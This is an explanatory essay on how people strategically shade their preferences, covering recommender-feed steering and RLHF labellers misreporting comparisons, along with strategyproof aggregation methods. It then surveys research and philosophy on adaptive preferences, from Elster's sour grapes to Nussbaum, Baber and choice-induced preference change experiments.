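Newer research suggests that some users do try to steer these systems, though it gives no reliable figure for how many. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, both to shape their own feeds and to resist what they saw as suppression of marginalised groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a small online survey in which 32 of 100 people said they had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Such behaviour requires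 users to think about more than their own recommendations.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) goes further and models users as leading the interaction. They commit to a pattern of engagement, and the platform adapts to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large field experiment, confirms that temporary changes in behaviour can have lasting effects on a feed. A platform ran a short content-moderation campaign, and its algorithm learned from how users behaved during it. Users' recommendations and engagement were still different after it ended. These users weren't necessarily trying to steer the algorithm, but the result shows that someone who tried could succeed.

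### When shading helps the learner

Shading can improve recommendations for both the user and the platform when the system's model of its users is too crude. In the 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that sorts viewers into only three types: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy and those who watch everything. One viewer enjoys 80 per cent of horror films and 10 per cent of comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform will classify her as someone who watches everything and show her equal numbers of both, and she will click on 45 per cent of its recommendations. If she ignores comedies, the platform will show her almost nothing but horror, and she will click on about 80 per cent.

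Suppose the platform changes its algorithm to show less violence and needs to predict what she would watch instead. Its records show that she never clicks on comedies, although she would enjoy one in ten. Cen and colleagues prove that data from strategic users under one algorithm may not predict their behaviour under another. Adding more types of viewer to the platform's model would normally help, but here it can make the results worse. Shading can therefore help a system serve someone under its current algorithm and still mislead a system that is trying to learn what she values.

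Groups of users can also improve recommendations for others. Fedorova and colleagues study a system that fills in missing ratings from broad patterns across users and so tends to overlook the tastes of a minority. If enough mainstream users engage with niche items, the system can pick up those tastes, but if they engage too much, it may treat them as members of the minority. The researchers tested this by training a recommender on data from the book site Goodreads that they altered to imitate such a campaign. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of overall accuracy.

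### Several people training one system

A campaign to promote niche books may help people whose tastes the system had missed. But when people who disagree about what an AI system should do train it together, one of them can steer it in their own favour and leave everyone else worse off. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how labellers, the people whose comparisons train a system through RLHF, can gain by lying. The following example is based on one in the paper.

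Suppose labeller 1 cares only about brevity, and labeller 2 cares only about how well an answer cites sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for sources. The system estimates each labeller's values from her comparisons and picks the answer with the higher total estimated score across the two labellers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeller 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
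| True value to labeller 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value labeller 1 reports if she pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she does this | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If labeller 1 pretends to dislike sources, she gets her favourite answer and labeller 2 gets nothing. She can do this without stating any numbers, by repeatedly choosing answers without sources over similar answers that have them. Making the same choice every time makes her dislike seem stronger, because under the choice rule a more consistent choice implies a larger difference in value.

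The damage can be much worse. Suppose ten labellers each value a detailed answer at 1 and a jokey one at 0. An eleventh values the detailed answer at 0 and the jokey one at 0.01. The jokey answer is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If she labels as though emoji were worth slightly more than 10 to her, the system will choose the jokey answer, and the true total value will fall from 10 to 0.01. She can do this because the method lets one person report a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

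Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, and it may be harder to exploit in this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this pooling has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and following her choice. If labellers always chose the answer they preferred, none of them could gain by lying, because each would already be giving that answer her full vote. But people choose inconsistently when they like two answers almost equally, so someone who wants to steer the system can gain influence by always choosing the one she slightly prefers.

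*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that, when the learner cannot see why labellers disagree, reward learning from their pooled labels works like a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. A labeller can then help her favourite answer by ranking its strongest competitor last. Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach a different result because they consider a model that gives a mix of answers reflecting the labellers' votes. If the model always gave the highest-scoring answer, a labeller would benefit from pushing a rival answer down to second place.

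### Why honesty can be costly

Developers could look for a training method that is strategyproof for labellers, as deferred acceptance is for students. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting. Under the theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets her favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes something the system could do, and each voter becomes a labeller who values her first choice at 1, her second at just under 1 and the rest at almost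 nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either obey one labeller or only ever choose between two options.

Suppose there are ten labellers and the method always picks the first labeller's top choice. She ranks X first and Y second, while the other nine rank Y first and X last. The method chooses X, even though X's total value across all ten labellers is about 1 and Y's is almost 10. A method that can only choose between two options also does badly when every labeller thinks both are nearly worthless.

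Choosing the dictator at random is fairer but doesn't solve the problem. If all ten labellers have different favourites but share the same second choice, any dictator will pick their own favourite, worth about 1 in total across the group, and the shared second choice, worth almost 10, will never win.

People's real preferences may rarely produce such bad results. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared random dictatorship with the best achievable welfare, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, partly because people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on direction and differed in how strongly they felt. But in theory the loss has no limit, and it is worst when a few people care strongly about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite.

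### Using the median

The trade-off becomes less severe if we restrict what people can disagree about. Suppose the only question is whether answers should contain more humour, and three labellers give humour weights of 1, −1 and −2, where a negative weight means they want less. The average is about −0.67, so a system that used it would cut humour. If the first labeller claimed a weight of 10, the average would rise to about 2.33 and the system would add humour. The median would be −1 in both cases. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Francis Galton's weight-guessing contest, in which nobody could have pulled the median guess towards their own by exaggerating.

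Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea in a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every set of weights within the margins of error.
3. Judge each possible way for the system to behave by the set of medians that makes it look worst, and choose the one that still does best.

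If the system knew everyone's weights exactly, no labeller could gain by lying. In practice, errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median, so lying sometimes benefits a labeller. The researchers prove a limit on how much she can gain. Ignoring smaller terms, the limit is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve it.

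The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Labellers must follow the choice rule, and their values must be weighted sums of features already available to the system. Their comparisons must also cover the full range of ways the system might behave. The system must be able to raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This last assumption fails in the example of brevity and sources, where the only way to get a briefer answer was to give up the sources.

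Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best achievable welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But this also requires the median weight to be close to the average, which it may not be. If 60 per cent of labellers give humour a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +4, the median is −1 and the average is +1, however many labellers there are. The system would cut humour even though adding it would do more good overall. Using the median stops people from exaggerating their preferences, but it also means that real strong preferences are ignored.

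Other methods try to limit how much people can gain by lying, rather than rule out any gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves a bound on this gain for groups that each want the system to give their favourite answer as often as possible.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments can take strong preferences into account without encouraging exaggeration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research that adapts Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which charge each person for the loss her report causes others. In the example of the two answers, labeller 1 gains 0.25 by lying, but labeller 2 loses 0.5. If labeller 1 had to pay that 0.5, she would be better off telling the truth. The method requires people to value answers in money, so wealth can be mistaken for strength of feeling, as happens when a learner infers what people want from what they will pay. Kleine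 Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real settings.

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In Chen, Feng and Yu's *Carrot and Stick* (2024), each person compares one pair of items and may receive a bonus or a penalty depending on what others report. If everyone else answers honestly, she earns the most on average by doing the same. This can discourage careless or random answers, but it assumes that she cares only about the payment. A labeller who cares strongly about how the system behaves may be willing to lose a few dollars to influence it.

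Such schemes also rely on assumptions about what people believe and how they respond to money. According to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the biggest practical obstacle is the assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs, although a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note that schemes that reward honesty on average may stop doing so if people receive a bonus only above a certain score. They propose a scheme that avoids this problem when questions have only two possible answers.

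A simpler method is to include a few questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gave online workers nine comparisons, two of which had clear right answers, and paid a bonus for getting both right. This checks whether workers are paying attention, but it would not catch someone who answered the obvious questions correctly and lied about the controversial ones.

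### Correcting for strategy or making it unnecessary

A learner could instead model how people shade and work backwards to what they want, as economists do with auctions and school lists. This is harder with clicks. In a first-price auction, everyone knows the rules and shades their bids downwards. On a platform, one user skips a cat video she enjoys and another clicks "like" on a song he hates. The learner would have to raise one estimate and lower the other, but it cannot tell from the clicks alone which correction each user needs. It would also have to know what each user believes about the algorithm, and the music-player experiment suggests that a sentence or two of instructions can change how people behave.

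Platforms may try to avoid the problem by using behaviour that people are less likely to control, such as how long they look at each post. Cen and colleagues (2023) warn that users will start to control this too once they find out, and recommend designing systems that people have no reason to manipulate, for instance by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. If the user in the first example could tell the platform that she wanted only one cat video a day, she could watch this one without spoiling her feed, though she would have to trust the platform to do as she asked.

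## Wants that adjust to what is available

People who cannot get something sometimes stop wanting it, and then even their honest choices no longer show what they once wanted. By contrast, the user who skips a cat video to protect her feed would still enjoy watching it, and the applicant who uses her last line for a safer school would still rather go to the selective one.

### The fox and the grapes

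The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster therefore doubted that the fox's preferences could justify keeping the grapes from him, even if he loses nothing going by those preferences alone.

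Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that for Elster this kind of change happens "behind the back" of the person, so the fox never decides to dislike grapes. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people recognise that their options are limited and deliberately change their wants to fit. For instance, a runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it.

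Adaptation is hard to distinguish from character planning. Elster called adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He stressed that adaptation is unconscious, but so are many ordinary changes in what we want. People rarely decide to become hungry, for example, and we don't consider their wish for food suspect. Elster also suggested that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas character planners are guided by preferences about what to prefer. Colburn tests this with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If the second want suppresses the first, she is guided by a preference about her preferences, yet she hardly seems freer.

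Colburn's own answer is that adaptation works only while the person is unaware of the reason for it. If the fox realised that he thought the grapes were sour only because they were out of reach, he could hardly go on thinking so. The runner, however, knows why she took up swimming and can still enjoy it.

Other responses to a limit can look like adaptation from the outside. A fox that tastes the grapes and finds them sour has learned something about them, and would leave them alone even if they were within easy reach. A fox that walks away still wanting the grapes is resigned, and would eat them if they fell to the ground. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party is practising precommitment. She removes an option because of what she wants, whereas in adaptation the limit comes first and the want adjusts to it.

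The fox in the fable may falsely believe the grapes are sour, which a single taste would correct, or he may have stopped liking sweet fruit, in which case tasting them would make no difference. People can change in either way, and it isn't always clear which change an experiment has measured.

### What she would have wanted

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) defines an adaptive preference as one that a person formed because the option she now prefers was available and the alternative was not. One of his examples is a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012 who prefers to stay unmarried because she can't marry the person she loves. Another, taken from the philosopher David Enoch, is a teenager who wants above all to be a composer but comes to prefer philosophy after learning that she has too little talent for music and plenty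 for philosophy.

It is often hard to find out what caused a preference. An alternative is to define adaptive preferences by what the person would have wanted in other circumstances. Suppose option a is open to her and option b is closed. Her preference for a is adaptive if both of these are true:

- she prefers a to b now, and would choose a even if b opened today
- she would not have preferred a to b if b had been open all along

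The table applies this definition to five students who have all ended up at their local school.

| Student | School she prefers now | School she would prefer if the selective one had always been open to her | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped wanting the selective school | Local | Selective | Yes |
| Would choose the local school with every option open | Local | Local | No |
| Wants the selective school because it is forbidden | Selective | Local | No |
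| Took the best place she could get | Selective | Selective | No |
| Asked for the local school to be safe | Selective | Selective | No |

The student who would choose the local school even if she could attend the selective one has not adapted, however few options she had. Her preference is harder to classify if she dislikes the selective school only because it rejected her, but would have come to dislike it after a term of its homework if it had admitted her. Her preference is adaptive under Pettigrew's definition because the rejection caused it, but not under the counterfactual definition, because she would have preferred the local school either way. To predict what she would want with better options, a learner needs the counterfactual definition.

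A student can want a place at a selective school more because she can't have one. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive. She might lose interest if the school offered her a place, so a system that learns values from choices shouldn't assume that people always want an option less when it is unavailable.

The student who took the best place she could get had limited options, but what she wanted did not change. Similarly, the woman facing eviction accepts a poor flat but still rates the good one higher. Pettigrew makes a similar point about a gay man whose religious community would expel him for having a relationship with a man. If he chooses a relationship with a woman so that he can stay, he is only comparing that relationship and membership of the community with a relationship with a man and expulsion. His preference is adaptive if he would choose the woman even when the choice did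 not affect his place in the community.

The student who played safe has changed only what she asks for. She would still accept a guaranteed place at the selective school, whereas the student whose wants have adapted would turn it down.

The counterfactual definition covers more cases than Elster's. It includes the injured runner, who changed her tastes on purpose but would not prefer swimming if she could still run. It could also include a girl who loves football because her town has a pitch, but who would have loved swimming more if the town had had a pool. She never failed at anything or gave anything up. As Pettigrew notes, nearly everyone's preferences respond to limited options in some way. We therefore learn little from calling a preference adaptive until we know which option was closed and why it would have been better for the person.

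### Liking what seems likely

Experiments can show whether people's wants change with their prospects. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each survey began with a forecast supposedly from experts. Depending on the version, it gave Al Gore or George W. Bush a lead of four or eight points, or predicted a tie. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

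Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher when each seemed more likely to win. The researchers call the higher ratings of Gore a sweet lemon effect. Democrats rated Gore lower when his chances looked worse, and there was weaker evidence that they rated Bush higher when his looked better. The forecasts had no clear effect on the ratings of people who supported neither party.

People also learn from a forecast what other voters think, and that alone might have persuaded some of them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which popular opinion played no part. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of either a very large or a small rise or cut in tuition fees. Students found a large rise less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large cut less desirable when it was less likely. Their ratings of small changes did not depend on the odds.

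In both experiments, people adjusted only when the outcome mattered to them. Kay and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier lottery experiment, in which people with better odds found the prize more attractive, but only if it was large. Elster associated adaptation mainly with devaluing what is out of reach, and character planning with learning to appreciate what is available. The sweet lemons complicate this contrast, because people came to appreciate what they expected to get, apparently without planning to.

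The students' ratings shifted, but whatever the odds, they rated a cut in fees as more desirable than a rise. An adaptive preference, as defined above, requires a change in which of two options a person prefers. A modest shift in ratings would cause that change only if she already liked the two about equally. Some students may also have taken a likely rise as a sign that the university needed the money, since the researchers' message attributed the estimated odds partly to Stanford's economic situation.

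### After a failure

The fox has tried and failed, which may affect him more than a forecast would. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports six experiments on failure with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants did a practice round of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half the participants that they had scored in the bottom fifth and the other half that they were in the top fifth. They then asked everyone to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they came in the top tenth on the real test.

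People who thought they had done badly predicted less happiness, and in the final experiment also less pride and gratitude. They were also more likely to say that the test had little to do with who they were or their future success. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the real test, the two groups were equally happy. The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them even after a bad start.

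The participants who did badly seem to have underestimated how much they would enjoy success, rather than stopped wanting it. When they then got a top score, they enjoyed it more than they had predicted. The surprise may have added to their happiness, though, so it's possible that they did care a little less about the test. Either way, a learner that asked them after the practice round how much they wanted to do well would have got a misleadingly low answer.

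Failure can also make success seem more attractive. *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 168 people took what the researchers called a fun quiz. They estimated weights in one part and quantities in the other, and received a good score on one and a bad score on the other. They tended to predict more happiness from a future high score on the part where they had done badly. They also thought it was harder to score well on that part, so success there may have seemed a greater achievement. In a second experiment with 407 people, a bad score lowered predicted happiness only when the test threatened people's view of themselves, so people might devalue a goal less if they missed it through bad luck.

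### Does choosing something make people like it more?

People may also adjust their wants to fit their own choices. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment that others have repeated in many forms. Participants rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has just turned down a lamp they liked can reduce that discomfort by deciding that the lamp wasn't so good.

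If this is right, a choice partly creates the preference that learners use it to measure. But Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's design can produce spreading even when nobody's tastes change, because ratings are imprecise and a person's choice gives further information about what she already liked.

Suppose half the participants value a lamp at 6 and a clock at 4, and the other half value them the other way round. Their ratings can be a point or two off. The researchers select people who happened to rate both objects at 5 and ask them to choose, and each person picks the object she really prefers. When the participants rate the objects again, their errors cancel out on average, so the chosen object averages 6 and the rejected one 4. The chosen object's rating has risen by a point and the rejected object's has fallen by a point, even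 though no participant's tastes have changed.

A control group that rates the objects twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Researchers commonly leave out participants who choose the object they had ranked lower, about a quarter of the total. These are the people most likely to reverse their rankings the second time. Similar people remain in the control group, which will therefore show less spreading even if choosing has no effect.

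Chen and Risen then asked people to rank objects twice before choosing between any of them. The objects that people went on to choose had already moved up between the two rankings, so the choice cannot have caused the move. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem was incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The objection to the original design still stands, because the change in rankings before any choice is an experimental result and does not depend on the theorem.

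### What better-controlled studies found

One remedy is to compare people who choose between their two ratings with people who choose after both. The second group shows how much the ratings spread apart because they are imprecise, and any extra spreading in the first group comes from the choice. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019) report in *Sour grapes and sweet victories* that early results were mixed, but several later studies found more spreading than imprecise ratings would explain. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined studies designed to remove the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

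Researchers can also give people a choice that their existing tastes could not have guided. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), participants rated holiday destinations, chose blindly between some of them, and rated them again. Their ratings still changed. Because the blind choice could not reveal their earlier preferences, Chen and Risen's explanation does not apply.

*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) looked for a similar effect with real money and did not find it. The researchers first offered each participant a choice between a lottery, *a*, and an alternative randomly selected to be either obviously better or obviously worse. This in effect determined whether the participant rejected *a* or chose it. They then offered her a choice between *a* and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. If choosing something makes people like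 it, those who had chosen *a* should have picked it again more often than those who had rejected it. In a large online sample, the two groups picked it almost equally often.

The conflict with the other studies may be smaller than it looks. People have little reason to feel torn about turning down an obviously worse lottery, so dissonance theory predicts little change in what they want. They can also judge a lottery easily from its prizes and odds, while someone who has never been to Greece or Thailand has only a vague idea of how much she would enjoy either. Choosing probably affects people's wants more when the options are hard to compare or the wants are vague to begin with. Many of the most important choices, including the choice of a school, are like this.

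Vinckier and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the fable of the fox and the grapes. They asked 66 hungry people to rate snacks, then let them try to win each one by squeezing a handgrip hard enough. Some targets were beyond a participant's strength. Participants later rated snacks higher if they had tried to win them, and slightly higher still if they had won them. Squeezing harder had no detectable effect on the ratings, so the researchers found no sign that people value a thing more because they worked for it.

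These changes were small. For someone who accepted half the offers, the estimates imply that accepted snacks gained about 0.18 standard deviations relative to declined ones. Among the snacks she tried for, the gap between those she got and those she didn't would be roughly half as large. Part of the first gap could come from imprecise ratings, as Chen and Risen warned. The researchers therefore compared mathematical models in which people's values stayed fixed with models in which their actions changed them. The models with changing values fitted the data better and also helped predict which snacks people would try for next. This suggests that people were not just adjusting their ratings to look consistent.

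### When a ranking changes what an option is worth

School applicants don't simply choose an option. They rank several and then receive one, perhaps their fourth choice. School administrators in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the economists Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), authors of *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, that parents just don't like getting a school they ranked low. If so, the same school may be worth less to a family that listed it fourth than to one that listed it first, even if both liked it equally before they applied. Kloosterman and Troyan write this as

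u(x) = v(x) + ρ(rank of x)

Here v(x) is what option x by itself is worth to someone, and ρ is the amount that her own ranking adds or takes away.

Participants put a money value on everyday objects, then ranked five of them: a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a pack of pens. An assignment procedure gave one object to each person to take home, who then valued it again. Subtracting the first value from the second gives ρ.

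Some groups used random serial dictatorship, a strategy-proof procedure that takes people in random order and gives each person the highest-ranked object on their list that is still available. In these groups, people who got their first choice valued it on average $2.87 more than before, and people who got their fifth choice valued it $0.69 less. Under immediate acceptance, people who got their first choice valued it only about $0.60 more, and the averages did not clearly decline from one rank to the next. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found a link between rank and value under both procedures, but they call their results mixed.

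Participants chose their own rankings, so changes in how much they liked the backpack could explain part of the link. Someone who came to like it more after first valuing it would rank it higher and also put a higher price on it the second time.

If rankings affect value, people have another reason, besides avoiding disappointment, to misreport under a strategy-proof procedure. Suppose a bag is worth $10 to someone and a bottle $9, and getting the object she ranked first adds $2. She has a 30 per cent chance of the bag if she ranks it first, and can always have the bottle. Ranking the bag first is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 9, or $9.90, on average. Ranking the bottle first is worth 9 + 2, or $11, even though she likes the bag more. Only about 40 per cent of participants under random serial dictatorship ranked the objects in line with their original values, compared with about 60 per cent in an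 earlier experiment that used money prizes. The difference fits the theory, but people also find it harder to rank a mug and a notebook consistently than two sums of money.

A city that surveys parents after assignment should therefore interpret the answers carefully. A family that ranked a school first because it was likely to get in may be more pleased with it than a family that ranked it third, partly because it got its "first choice". Ranking schools strategically can thus slightly change what people actually want.

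### From minutes to a lifetime

Most of these experiments measure changes over minutes, but some changes last much longer. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people chose between pairs of similar holiday destinations. They rated the ones they had chosen more highly immediately afterwards and again three years later. The change appeared only when they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had told them what to pick. Vinckier and colleagues note that the effect of choosing is more reliable when people remember what they chose, so some participants may have been justifying their earlier choice.

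People who have gone without good schools or enough food for decades might adjust their wants much more than students rating a change in fees, since they meet the same limit again and again and may live among others who have stopped hoping too. Kay and colleagues found adjustment only when the outcome mattered, which also suggests larger effects outside the laboratory. But it's probably harder to talk yourself out of wanting food than out of wanting a high test score. Many of the Mexico City students who didn't put elite schools at the top of their lists still told researchers they wanted those schools most.

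LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster described only one kind of adaptation, in which a person rejects something she has been unable to get. Someone who has faced a limit all her life may adapt differently. A girl who has never met anyone who went to university, for example, may never have wanted to go. She has no failure to explain away and no discomfort to relieve, so we can learn little about her from experiments on failure and dissonance. She still meets the counterfactual definition if she would have wanted to go had university always been open to her.

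It can be very hard to tell whether a particular person's wants have adjusted to what is available. Pettigrew uses an example from the philosopher Serene Khader, in which a woman in a patriarchal society eats too little so that her husband and children can have more, although there is plenty for everyone. She values this sacrifice and defends it. Her society also punishes women who refuse to make it, so she might be choosing hunger only to avoid punishment. To find out, someone would have to remove the punishment and see whether she ate more. If she still ate too little, the next step would be to compare her with women who had never faced the punishment, but they would probably differ from her in many other ways.

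## Whether adjusted wants should count

Suppose the woman who eats too little really does prefer her husband and children to have the food, and isn't just avoiding punishment. A charity working in her village would still have to decide whether to act on that preference. Doing so would help her to go hungry, but refusing would overrule a woman who has probably had little say in anything else.

### The argument for discounting them

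Philosophers who think a preference like hers deserves less than the usual weight tend to rely on some version of this argument:

1. What a person wants should count because satisfying it is good for her, or because it respects her autonomy, meaning her control over her own life.
2. An adaptive preference exists because other options were closed, not because the thing she prefers is better.
3. Satisfying a preference with that origin neither benefits her nor respects her autonomy.
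4. An adaptive preference should therefore count for less than other preferences do.

Suppose an applicant wanted to go to the selective school when she was eleven but now prefers the local one. Normally her preference would be a good reason to send her to the local school, since she probably knows what suits her and it is her life. But she might have come to prefer the local school no matter how good the selective one was. Her preference would then be weak evidence of which school is better for her, and by following it we would let the people who put her off the selective school decide where she goes.

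The argument provides no alternative guide. One could accept all of it and still think her discounted preference is a better guide than a stranger's opinion.

### Sen's widows and Nussbaum's villagers

Much of the argument's influence comes from Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who both worked on poverty in India. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes one of Sen's main examples, a 1944 survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows in India tended to be especially short of food and health care. Sen concluded that a policy based on how satisfied people are would overlook those who had accepted the most deprivation without complaint.

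The survey asked about health, not wants, so it can't show that the widows had stopped wanting food or medicine. But it suggests that deprived people's reports can be wrong in a predictable direction. We can say this only because other evidence about widows' health contradicted the survey answers.

Nussbaum adds the case of Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad, but also that women just had to put up with it. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, and did not complain that women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, or that her husband spent his wages on himself. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government awareness programme, they began demanding clean water,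 electricity and a health visitor.

Nussbaum argues that if all existing preferences counted equally, we would have to conclude that Jayamma's wages should stay as they were and that the villagers had not needed clean water. She and Sen would judge how well people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum also proposes a list of central capabilities that every government should guarantee without forcing people to use them. For example, a government would have to make sure that the woman who eats too little could eat enough, but she could still choose not to.

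Sen never committed to a list, but Nussbaum thinks his examples depend on one. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many children want to fly. People drop such wants when they learn they can't satisfy them, much as the fox does with the grapes, and are usually better off for it. Nobody thinks society should help a short man recover his lost desire to play professional basketball. Nussbaum considers Jayamma's case different because Jayamma gave up on something people have a right to.

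This is a big concession, because it means adaptation alone doesn't discredit a preference. Nussbaum needs an independent account of what people are entitled to before she can say which adaptive preferences to worry about. With that account, she could have said Jayamma deserved equal pay without knowing how Jayamma's wants formed.

The origin of a preference still matters when someone uses the preference to justify the conditions that produced it. Nussbaum draws here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that laws help create preferences and so can't be justified just by appealing to those preferences. A city that had kept poor children out of its selective schools for decades could not defend the exclusion by pointing out that few of them now apply.

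### Adaptation or a sensible bargain?

The philosopher H. E. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that most of these women had adapted at all. In her view, Jayamma would have jumped at a better job. But she looked at how life went for other women like her, concluded reasonably that she had no chance of one, and decided not to make herself miserable about it. Baber sets out her likely preferences, from best to worst:

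- a better job, without feeling frustrated
- her present job, without feeling frustrated
- her present job, and feeling frustrated

Jayamma could not have the first, so she did as well as she could by getting the second. Similarly, a woman might stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. She is better off than she would be on the street, but still badly off, and if we go by her preferences, we have strong reason to offer her somewhere safe to live.

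Baber distinguishes a preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another, from a felt desire. She has trained herself to stop craving bread and cheese, and walks past them in the supermarket. But she would still choose them over vegetables and tofu if they didn't make her gain weight. If well-being only meant having no unsatisfied cravings, getting rid of a craving would be as good as satisfying it. On Baber's account, a low-calorie Stilton would make her better off than her self-control does, because she would get something she still prefers. Likewise, clean water would improve the villagers' lives even if they never longed for it.

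Nussbaum could reply that Jayamma not only accepted a bad job but seemed not to realise that anyone was wronging her. Baber calls this speculation and says that Nussbaum never discussed such ideas with Jayamma. But the ranking Baber drew up on Jayamma's behalf is also speculative, and Jayamma's silence at the kiln fits both accounts.

A more general difficulty is that Baber counts what a person would choose "after due deliberation, given all relevant information". By this standard the villagers preferred clean water before they knew it was possible. That may well be right, since they were pleased with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. But it means Baber gives weight to the wants people would have if they knew more, rather than the wants they have now, and this is close to what her opponents recommend. She also accepts that real adaptation sometimes happens, though she thinks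 it is rarer than many writers suggest. If the woman who eats too little would turn down food even when well informed and free to take it, Baber's theory implies that she is better off without it.

The distinction between adapting and bargaining matters in practice, whichever is more common. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that when someone has picked the best of several bad options, taking it away without giving her a better one adds "insult to injury". A court would do this if it dissolved the marriage of a woman with nowhere else to go.

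### Does it matter where a want came from?

Circumstances shape almost all wants, so their influence alone is not enough to discredit one. If a girl wants to play football because her town has a pitch, nobody would ignore her wish for that reason. Anyone who wants to discount adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options, therefore has to explain what is wrong with the way those preferences arise.

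Enoch suggests that people often form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to believe it, but the money is no evidence that it's true. The teenager who couldn't become a composer is in a similar position if she comes to prefer philosophy only because it hurts to go on wanting music. Her reason concerns the pain of wanting, not the merits of either career. Enoch therefore thinks there is something irrational about many adaptive preferences, even when having them is a very good idea.

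But he doesn't think this makes the teenager's preference any less her own. If she wants to study philosophy, a friend who respects her autonomy will still help her.

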